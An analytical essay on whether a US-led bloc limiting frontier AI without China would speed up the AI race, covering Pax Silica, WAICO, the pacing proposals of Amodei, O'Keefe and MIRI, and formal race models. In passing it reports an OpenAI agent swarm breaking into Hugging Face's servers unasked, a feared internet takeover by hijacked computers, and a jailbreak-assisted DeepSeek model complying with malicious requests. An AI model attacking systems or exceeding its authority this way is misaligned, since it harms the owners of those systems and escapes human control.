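# Whether leaving China out of an AI regime would intensify the race it aims to slow

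## What leaving China out would mean, and what is in dispute

Specialists in AI governance disagree about whether an agreement between the United States and its allies to limit the most capable AI systems would work without China or defeat its own purpose. China has the strongest AI developers outside the United States, and an agreement without it would leave them free to continue. Some supporters of a slowdown accept this because they expect that a group of allies with a head start could slow down together. Critics expect that Beijing would see the agreement as an attempt to hold China back and would respond by speeding up its AI development, which would intensify the race the agreement is meant to slow.

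Calls for a slowdown have grown louder in the United States. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry, after an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down too. She also noted that the leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

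### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A regime is a set of rules that states agree on for developing frontier AI, with a body or procedure to apply them. The rules might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a model to pass certain tests before its developer builds a stronger one. A statement of shared concern, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, does not count as a regime. China signed that declaration in November 2023, along with the United States and more than two dozen other countries, but it set no limits to enforce. The bloc is the group of states inside a US-led regime that does not include China.

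Exclusion means that China is absent because the members did not invite it, or because they set terms it could not accept. If Beijing turns down an open invitation, that is a refusal, and anger at being excluded cannot explain what it does afterward.

Pacing is deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. How long a bloc could afford to do it depends on its lead, the number of months by which the outsider trails. (A gap in test scores like Stanford's does not give the lead directly. Whether 2.7 percent amounts to three weeks of work or six months depends on how fast scores are rising.)

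Some arithmetic shows how pacing and the lead bear on each other. Take the normal pace of progress as 1, and suppose the bloc slows to a pace *p* while the outsider moves at a pace *q*. The outsider then gains *q* − *p* months of progress every month, and a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* / (*q* − *p*) months.

If a bloc with a hypothetical nine-month lead halves its pace, an outsider moving at the normal pace would draw level in 18 months. If the outsider speeds up by a fifth, it would draw level in about 13. China's acceleration would therefore end the bloc's lead sooner, but the lead would end eventually even if China did not react. The calculation also assumes that the outsider's progress does not depend on what the bloc publishes, sells or fails to guard, so it probably overstates how quickly the outsider would catch up.

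Race intensity includes both how fast rivals build more capable AI and how much safety work they give up to do so. The two can change independently. Hajdari reported that, according to industry observers, some Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability instead. More chips might let those laboratories build capable AI faster and also do more safety work.

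### Three ways of leaving China out

The simplest way to leave China out is a closed club, whose members write the rules and invite one another but not China. Such a club could offer its members benefits as well as restraint. At their June 2026 summit, the leaders of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

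A club can also be open to any state that accepts certain conditions, such as inspections of its large data centres. If China stayed out of such a club, it could be hard to say whether it had been excluded or had refused to join. China might accept inspectors who visit American sites on the same terms, but it could hardly accept a demand that the Communist Party first give up its control over Chinese AI companies. Most real conditions would fall somewhere between those two, and each side would have a motive to describe them in its own favour.

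The harshest version of exclusion pairs the club with export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad. The controls would give China another reason to hurry but also deny it some of the resources it would need, so one cannot tell from motives alone whether they would speed China up or slow it down.

### What exists in late 2026

No such regime exists for frontier AI. Two rival groupings have formed, one around Washington and one around Beijing, but neither limits frontier development.

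Pax Silica, the American initiative, deals with the supply chains on which AI depends, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that by August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and that 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, mentions "frontier foundation models" only in a list of technologies on which the signatories want to work together. The signatories also promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control",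 but do not name China. Lokmat Times, in *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, described the aim more explicitly as keeping such technology from "countries of concern".

In November 2026 ten participants went further in the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today published in *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that includes anything whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed include one on security and resilience and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". All of this concerns who gets access to the technology, and the declaration does not limit what its members can train.

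The rest of the American programme is even less favourable to limits. MLex summarised the AI Opportunity Statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology", as the news agency IANS quoted him in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Nextgov reported in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) that the Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on any framework for developing AI, though it still talks to allies about particular harms. Pax Silica's members joined to build more, so turning it into a bloc that paces frontier AI would take much more than an extra clause.

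China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, reported that another eight joined soon afterwards (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). Klerk.ru later put the total at 38 (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. No G7 or EU country was among the founders (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

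WAICO has some of the machinery that a regime would need, but no rules about frontier AI for that machinery to apply. It is a formal intergovernmental organisation, with a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, whereas the Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding. SESEC summarises WAICO's three priorities as building up AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand for AI, and supporting the United Nations. At the launch, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen security. But just before the accompanying conference opened, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treated strong models and the push to write the rules as parts of one strategy. At WAICO's first summit, in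 Beijing, Iran's delegates sought wider rather than slower development, asking for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times, in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

Any state may join WAICO under its founding agreement, and in November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that China would welcome the United States, according to UA.News's *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. If Washington stays out on those terms, it is refusing to join rather than being excluded. The same would be true of Beijing if it stayed out of a US-led regime that was equally open.

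Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its minister for artificial intelligence, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the accession to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In August Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both, and its dual membership may not last. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), in The Times of Central Asia, described a draft letter from the US State Department, first reported by Reuters, which warned that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership of competing initiatives. The department had not publicly adopted that position. For now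 a country can belong to both, and there may be little reason to prevent this in minerals and uranium, where Kazakhstan matters most.

American export controls do not depend on Pax Silica, and they have been applied to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, according to *Tug-of-War*, a post on the blog AI Central, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US nationals' access to two of its models for about 18 days. Such an order also shuts out citizens of allied countries. Late 2026 thus looks most like a club with export controls but no regime, since the members guard the technology together but have no agreement limiting what they build.

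### Four links between exclusion and a faster race

The critics' argument rests on the security dilemma, a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Applied to AI, it needs four things to happen in turn:

1. Beijing reads the bloc as containment, a policy of holding back China's power.
2. That reading strengthens the people in China who argue for speed.
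3. China then moves faster or takes less care.
4. The members answer by dropping their own limits.

Chinese officials might quietly welcome a bloc that mainly binds its own members, because it slows down the competitors China is trying to catch. They would be much more likely to see it as containment if the same states were also withholding chips from China.

If China saw its exclusion as hostile, that could just as easily help officials who want China to make its own chips, or diplomats who want a rival organisation, as the advocates of speed. It might also change very little, because China's ambition would predate the bloc by nine years. Chatham House noted that in 2017 China set itself the goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.

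If Chinese laboratories already use every chip they can get, more political will to go faster would make little difference in the short run. Safety precautions are easier to change, since a new chip factory takes years to build, while a government can loosen its safety reviews in a week. Chinese models must pass government checks on safety and content before release, so anyone looking for a Chinese reaction should probably watch for changes to those checks as well as the release dates of new models.

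Finally, the members might keep their limits even if China accelerated, provided their lead was long enough. They might also abandon the limits without any Chinese acceleration, because companies lobbied against them or voters lost interest. In an intermediate case, China continues at the same pace as before, and the members give up their limits because they see their lead shrinking. China's absence would then have undone the regime without any Chinese reaction to it, and the damage would have been the same if China had refused to join rather than been excluded.

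One can find each of the four links plausible and still doubt the full spiral, because all four must hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding once the one before it has held, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent (0.8⁴). At 60 percent each, it is about 13 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and they do not give the chance that exclusion does harm, because if China cut its safety work, the race would be worse even if every member kept its limits.

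### Compared with what?

Whether excluding China would intensify the race depends on what exclusion is compared with, and there are at least three alternatives. The first is a regime that includes China. The nearest thing to it so far is the AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026, which is a forum for talks and sets no limits. The second is no regime at all, with open competition and free trade in chips. The third is today's arrangement, which has export controls but no regime.

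Suppose, using made-up figures, that Chinese frontier AI now advances at a speed of 100, and that it would advance at 70 under a joint regime, at 110 if it faced a bloc with export controls, and at 120 under open competition, where China could buy all the chips it wanted. The bloc would then add 40 points to Chinese speed compared with the joint regime and 10 compared with today's arrangement, but subtract 10 compared with open competition. Two people could therefore agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether exclusion makes China race harder, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. The members' own speed matters too. If the bloc reduced it from 100 to 60, the two sides together would be slower than they are today, even though China had sped up.

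If a government could bring China into a joint regime, it should compare a bloc that excludes China with that regime. If it could not, today's export controls are the fairer comparison. Much of the dispute is over whether Washington could bring China in.

None of the evidence on these questions comes from a frontier AI regime in operation. Formal models can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions fit Beijing. Simulated races and survey experiments record choices made in simplified settings, usually by people who have never run a government. Earlier regimes that began without China involved real states and real stakes, but they are few, and none dealt with a technology that changes this quickly. Official Chinese statements are evidence of how Beijing wants others to see its motives. China's budgets, chip purchases and safety rules are harder to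 fake, but they have many causes besides American policy. The members' record of restraint bears only on the last link, where it may be the best evidence available.

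## The arguments for a bloc and against it

The idea of a democratic AI bloc is older than the idea of using one to slow AI development. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on its rivals and offer them a share in the benefits of AI, until they decided they would do better to accept the deal than to keep competing. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it. He pointed out that "scaling quickly" meant racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as a person.

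The entente was a plan to win the AI race. Amodei still thinks that slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he concluded that export controls had become "even more existentially important", a phrase ChinaTalk quoted back to him in an interview. By his count, China then had one company that could build models at or near the frontier, and the United States had three to five.

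By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has already promised to do this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far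 as that is possible and they can verify compliance. The second step would create something close to a bloc, and the third would be the attempt to bring in China.

### What supporters expect from a lead

Supporters of a bloc start from the claim that closely matched rivals cannot risk slowing down. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes this case most fully. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, Anthropic argues, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

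It is plausible that a wider gap between American and Chinese laboratories would lead either side to take more care, but Anthropic's evidence suggests something slightly different, that Chinese laboratories take less care than American ones. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures do not show that a wider gap would make either side more careful, and the American laboratories did their better safety work with Chinese rivals only months behind them.

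The argument's next step is that a lead gives its holder room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by putting extra work into safety at the critical moment. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models have become worth studying. If China keeps to its present pace, it will reach a capability first whenever a bloc delays that capability by longer than its lead, so the bloc would need a lead of at least a year or two to gain that extra time.

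The present lead is shorter than that. Anthropic estimated it in May at several months or more, and so does Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies stop Chinese laboratories from smuggling advanced chips or renting them in data centres abroad, and also stop distillation, the harvesting of a rival model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic's confidence comes mostly from the supply of chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The room to slow down therefore depends on a lead that does not exist yet, and the forecast of that lead depends on how well governments police smugglers and fraudulent accounts.

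Whether a year or two would be enough is a harder empirical question. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) until people know how to do so safely. Someone who shares their view of the problem will see little value in an 18-month lead, even if the bloc holds it securely.

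A lead over China also does nothing about the competition among American companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI would pass it. Supporters therefore need coordination inside the bloc, and Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of it are legally difficult. (He presumably has competition law in mind, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look a lot like a cartel.)

Allies contribute less to this part of the plan than one might expect. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) listed four leading frontier developers, all of them American companies that Washington could bind with its own laws. Allied countries matter partly because they might otherwise attract developers with looser rules, but mainly because they control the chips. By O'Keefe's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that can build the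 most advanced machines for making them. The United States and its allies together account for more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain. The greatest power a bloc would add to American law is therefore control over who gets chips, which is also what Beijing has most reason to fear.

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, built his design for an allied club around that power. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to common safety standards, sharing the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undercutting the rules. The last commitment would require export controls on chips and perhaps on large amounts of cloud computing, and O'Keefe thought the club might at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. The member states would negotiate the standards,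 an international body would issue them, and each government would apply them at home. The body's inspectors and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

The design depends on governments regulating their own AI companies in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledged that they might go easy on national champions for security reasons, and might find it even harder to regulate AI they were developing themselves.

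Finally, supporters expect that a strong bloc could bargain with China later. Anthropic holds that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because the advantage gives it leverage. A country that trails badly has more to gain from a deal that gives it access to better technology. But it may refuse to sign anything before it has caught up, for fear of making its inferiority permanent, and the leading country needs a deal less as its lead grows. Logic alone does not settle whether a large lead makes a deal more likely. The records of earlier technology and arms negotiations are better evidence.

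### The security dilemma

Critics worry that China would speed up while the bloc was building its lead, even if Washington and Beijing would both prefer that everyone go slowly. Neither can see into the other's laboratories, so Washington builds a lead as a precaution. Beijing can see the lead but cannot be sure of the motive, so it speeds up in case Washington uses its advantage. Washington then takes the Chinese acceleration as proof that it needed the lead, and tries to extend it. This can happen without either government being aggressive, as long as each is unsure what the other intends and a wrong guess could do great harm.

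Such guesses are harder to make about AI than about most weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. Self-improving AI might also turn a small lead into a decisive one very quickly, so a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long. The paper describes three dangers in a race under these conditions: the United States might lose, the two countries might go to war, or humans might lose control of AI altogether.

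Amodei himself has given some of the best reasons for China to be alarmed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A Chinese official who believed this could hardly accept a two-year gap and hope it would not grow. A more convincing case for having a lead therefore gives China a stronger reason to prevent one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, although he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

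One reply is that China will race whatever the bloc does. If Beijing is already going as fast as it can, Washington can't provoke it into going faster, and holding back to reassure it would achieve nothing. Chhabra (2025) made this argument in testimony to the US Senate, saying that the Communist Party knows where it is behind and is mobilising "vast national resources" to catch up and overtake. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep as large a lead as possible.

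Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, argues instead that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this line from a chapter he wrote, and they largely agree. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the level of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies with an interest in the matter. But they worry that the story could come true, because China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is already doing so.

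Chhabra and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right, because they are talking about different races. A country can spend heavily to catch up in AI without planning to build superintelligence. According to Brookings, China's national programmes are mostly about using AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. China's military and security agencies want it too. If that is still the main Chinese effort, Beijing has a good deal of room to speed up, and a hostile bloc could do real damage by giving it a reason to. If China is already racing toward superintelligence as fast as it can, the critics' warning comes too late to matter. Much of the dispute therefore depends on China's aims and how firmly it holds them, which may differ between the Chinese leadership and individual companies.

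Tegmark's objection is more radical, because he denies that the winner of such a race would gain anything. He thinks people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. If the West races, he argues, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Whichever side finished first would then release a system that nobody could control, and both sides would lose. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

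Tegmark's main target was the 2024 plan to scale quickly. Amodei's proposal to pace progress addresses only part of his criticism, because Amodei still wants to stay ahead of China and still expects the United States to build very powerful systems. Tegmark would have each country ban AI that it cannot control, as it bans unsafe drugs, and freely develop useful "tool AI". He expects the United States and China to do this out of self-interest, with no treaty needed at the start. That would remove the security dilemma only if both governments came to share his estimate of the danger.

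One commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was about which disaster to fear more, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. People who mainly fear authoritarian rule will accept a risky lead in AI to prevent it, while those who mainly fear losing control will think the lead matters little. The likelihood of each disaster is a poorly understood empirical question, but how to weigh one against the other is a question of values.

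### Why limits and chip controls together look like a freeze

Limits that bound only the bloc's own members would help China catch up, but Amodei wants more than those limits. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. A country that slows down can keep its lead only if its rival also slows down, either by agreement or because it cannot get enough chips. Until there is an agreement, the lead therefore depends on denying China chips.

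Anthropic openly says it wants tighter chip controls because they would limit China's computing power and so slow its progress in AI. Beijing might object even if the bloc slowed down too. If the bloc halved its own pace and chip controls halved China's, the gap between them would stay the same for as long as the arrangement lasted. The members would call this a safety measure, and for them it might be one. But China would remain in second place under rules it had no part in writing, and it would have to trust that the members were really holding back.

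Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how an early concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general became a concern about China in particular. In October 2022 the United States introduced sweeping export controls to slow China's progress. Chinese officials would probably treat a regime that began now, at least four years later, as an addition to those controls.

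Supporters have not always chosen words that would discourage this. In his June essay, Amodei hoped that democracies would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci quoted phrases about China from the September essay, including "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and doubted that anyone would come to the negotiating table after hearing them. He also cited a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he acknowledged that the study was about the public rather than leaders. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Chinese state media took the September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

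A freeze would also benefit whichever companies are ahead when it begins. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's stake in a freeze does not make Amodei's argument wrong, and binding outside inspection would burden the company too. But that stake gives Beijing another reason to suspect a commercial motive behind the talk of safety.

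Supporters could answer that going without chip controls would be worse, because China would catch up sooner and the bloc would have less time to go slowly. Anthropic adds that the controls cannot be the reason Beijing wants to be self-sufficient, because it was investing heavily in its own chip industry years before they began. That is true, but the controls may still have made the effort larger or more urgent.

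### Whether an open door would help

The bloc could soften the signal by offering China membership on stated terms. In his June essay, Amodei proposed starting with like-minded democracies and gradually admitting less similar countries that are prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. O'Keefe wanted membership open to most states willing to accept his three commitments. Under either plan, China could escape the chip controls by complying with the rules, an option today's controls don't offer.

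How much this would reassure Beijing depends on the terms. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. His examples for the United States include a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and an end to bulk surveillance that uses purchased data. China could qualify only if the Communist Party changed how it governs. Chinese officials could reasonably call such terms exclusion, even though Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

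O'Keefe asked for less, and he deliberately left open whether membership should be limited to democracies, because countries face the dangers of AI whatever their political system and China had shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe. China could in principle accept his commitments. The other members would then have to sell it advanced chips, and it would soon have much of the computing power it lacks. Anthropic regards that lack as the foundation of the American lead, so Washington might not want China to accept such an offer, and Beijing would probably suspect this.

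Nobody has tested whether offering China membership would change its behaviour on frontier AI, but the offer could still be worth making. If China accepted inspections, the members would learn something important about its intentions. A refusal of terms that other rivals of the United States had accepted would make the accusation that the bloc exists to contain China somewhat less persuasive in third countries. That might keep more countries on the bloc's side, though it would not slow any Chinese laboratory.

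### Whether limits can wait for China

Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that leaving China out would be a problem even if Beijing took no offence, because the dangers Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escaped human control, would threaten members and non-members alike. Ryan therefore thinks that a regime must be able to monitor the risks wherever they arise, including in rival states. He also argues that countries are unlikely to follow rules they did not help write. His model is the system built around the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

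Ryan takes up an objection that Amodei had not made, that compliance may be too hard to check. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start early on AI. He wants a United Nations process on how to verify frontier AI before the next big advance. He also wants an authority broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

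The example can also support the opposite conclusion. If limits must wait until every major power agrees, any one of them can block the limits by walking out, as Washington did in 2001. A bloc can begin with its own members, including the American companies most likely to build the most dangerous systems first. Rules for those companies would also protect people in China. Ryan is right that such rules could not be enough on their own, since the danger would return as soon as a Chinese company reached the same capability, but they might still be worth having until then.

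Others argue that China would make any agreement worse by joining it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that the rule of law will generally hold the United States and its allies to what they sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect shared rules to burden the United States more than China, and point to China's habit of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

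A government's past compliance is evidence of how far to trust it, but even a very bad record would not show that leaving China out is safer. Outside the regime, China would not be bound by the rules and could do openly what a cheating member would have to hide. Exclusion does protect members from slowing down in the mistaken belief that China has slowed down too. Good inspections would also prevent that mistake, so the choice depends on whether inspections can be good enough.

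### What the members would do with their lead

Whoever holds a lead can slow down, but might instead extend it, use it to win customers, or turn it into military power. Rendall and colleagues make this objection to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to slow down. They write that he assumed Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. They also doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence first and then dictate terms. That plan assumes that China would not attack while it still could, and that afterwards it would either give in or could be disarmed without unacceptable losses.

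Anthropic's own picture of success is not very reassuring on this point. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, American laboratories are releasing models far more capable than their predecessors, and American AI has become the backbone of the world economy. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. But it does not describe the laboratories slowing down, and one would normally expect a lead to stop growing if its holder were spending it on caution. (It could keep growing if China had even greater trouble getting chips.)

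The September essay puts much more weight on restraint but keeps the aim of staying ahead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down. If the members insist on a safe margin over China, they can give up only the part of the lead beyond that margin, and they may disagree about what margin is safe. President Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", might not consider any lead large enough to justify slowing down.

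Critics can doubt the bloc without showing that China would speed up. They can argue that its members would build the lead, alarm China in the process, and then never use the lead for safety. Supporters can reply that members without a lead would be even less likely to slow down. That seems right, but it shows only that a lead would help, not that it would be enough. The members' behaviour will be better evidence on this than either side's arguments.

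### Starting with China instead

MIRI's proposal avoids the containment problem by making China a founder. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, so neither would have to stay ahead of the other. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and others would join over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

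The agreement would limit the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough to forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models.

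Each government would expect the other to hide chips, so the proposed system would not be based on voluntary declarations. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Officials would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, because methods for checking chips remotely are still immature. The United States and China would also each verify compliance themselves, so neither would have to rely entirely on an international body.

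Even perfect tracking of chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. By an estimate the authors cite, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 10²³, well below the limit. The agreement would therefore also ban some kinds of AI research. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which the authors think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This may be the hardest part to verify, since a new algorithm takes up no space and uses no electricity until someone runs it.

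Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Under the plan, non-members would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and a country that tried to build superintelligence could face stronger measures. Ryan's complaint about rules written by a few for everyone else would therefore apply to a council of two, at least at the start. Unlike a bloc without China, though, the plan would include the only country now close to the United States in frontier AI.

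The two approaches could be partly combined. The proposal would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full agreement in stages. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged Washington and Beijing to discuss pacing in their AI dialogue. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. A bloc could adopt its own limits during such talks, though every new chip control would make the talks more difficult.

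Supporters of a bloc disagree with this mainly on timing. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts now but expects the talks to achieve more once the United States is far ahead, which it hopes will happen by 2028. Amodei warns of a swarm that could take over the internet in the six to twelve months after September 2026. If he is right, serious bargaining with China cannot wait for the lead that Anthropic thinks would make it most productive.

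## What formal models of races predict

Whether a bloc would calm the race or intensify it depends on a few quantities, such as how far ahead the bloc is and how much each side would mind losing. Mathematical models of technology races show how these quantities interact. In a typical model, two or more players compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. If the winner took too few precautions, the resulting disaster harms everyone, including careful players.

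The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for all the players. Each might want everyone to be careful but not want to be the only careful one.

### Fewer teams, more enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

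The temptation to cut corners depends on the enmity between the teams, *e*. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If Δ is larger than *e*, it takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by going below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try to overtake.

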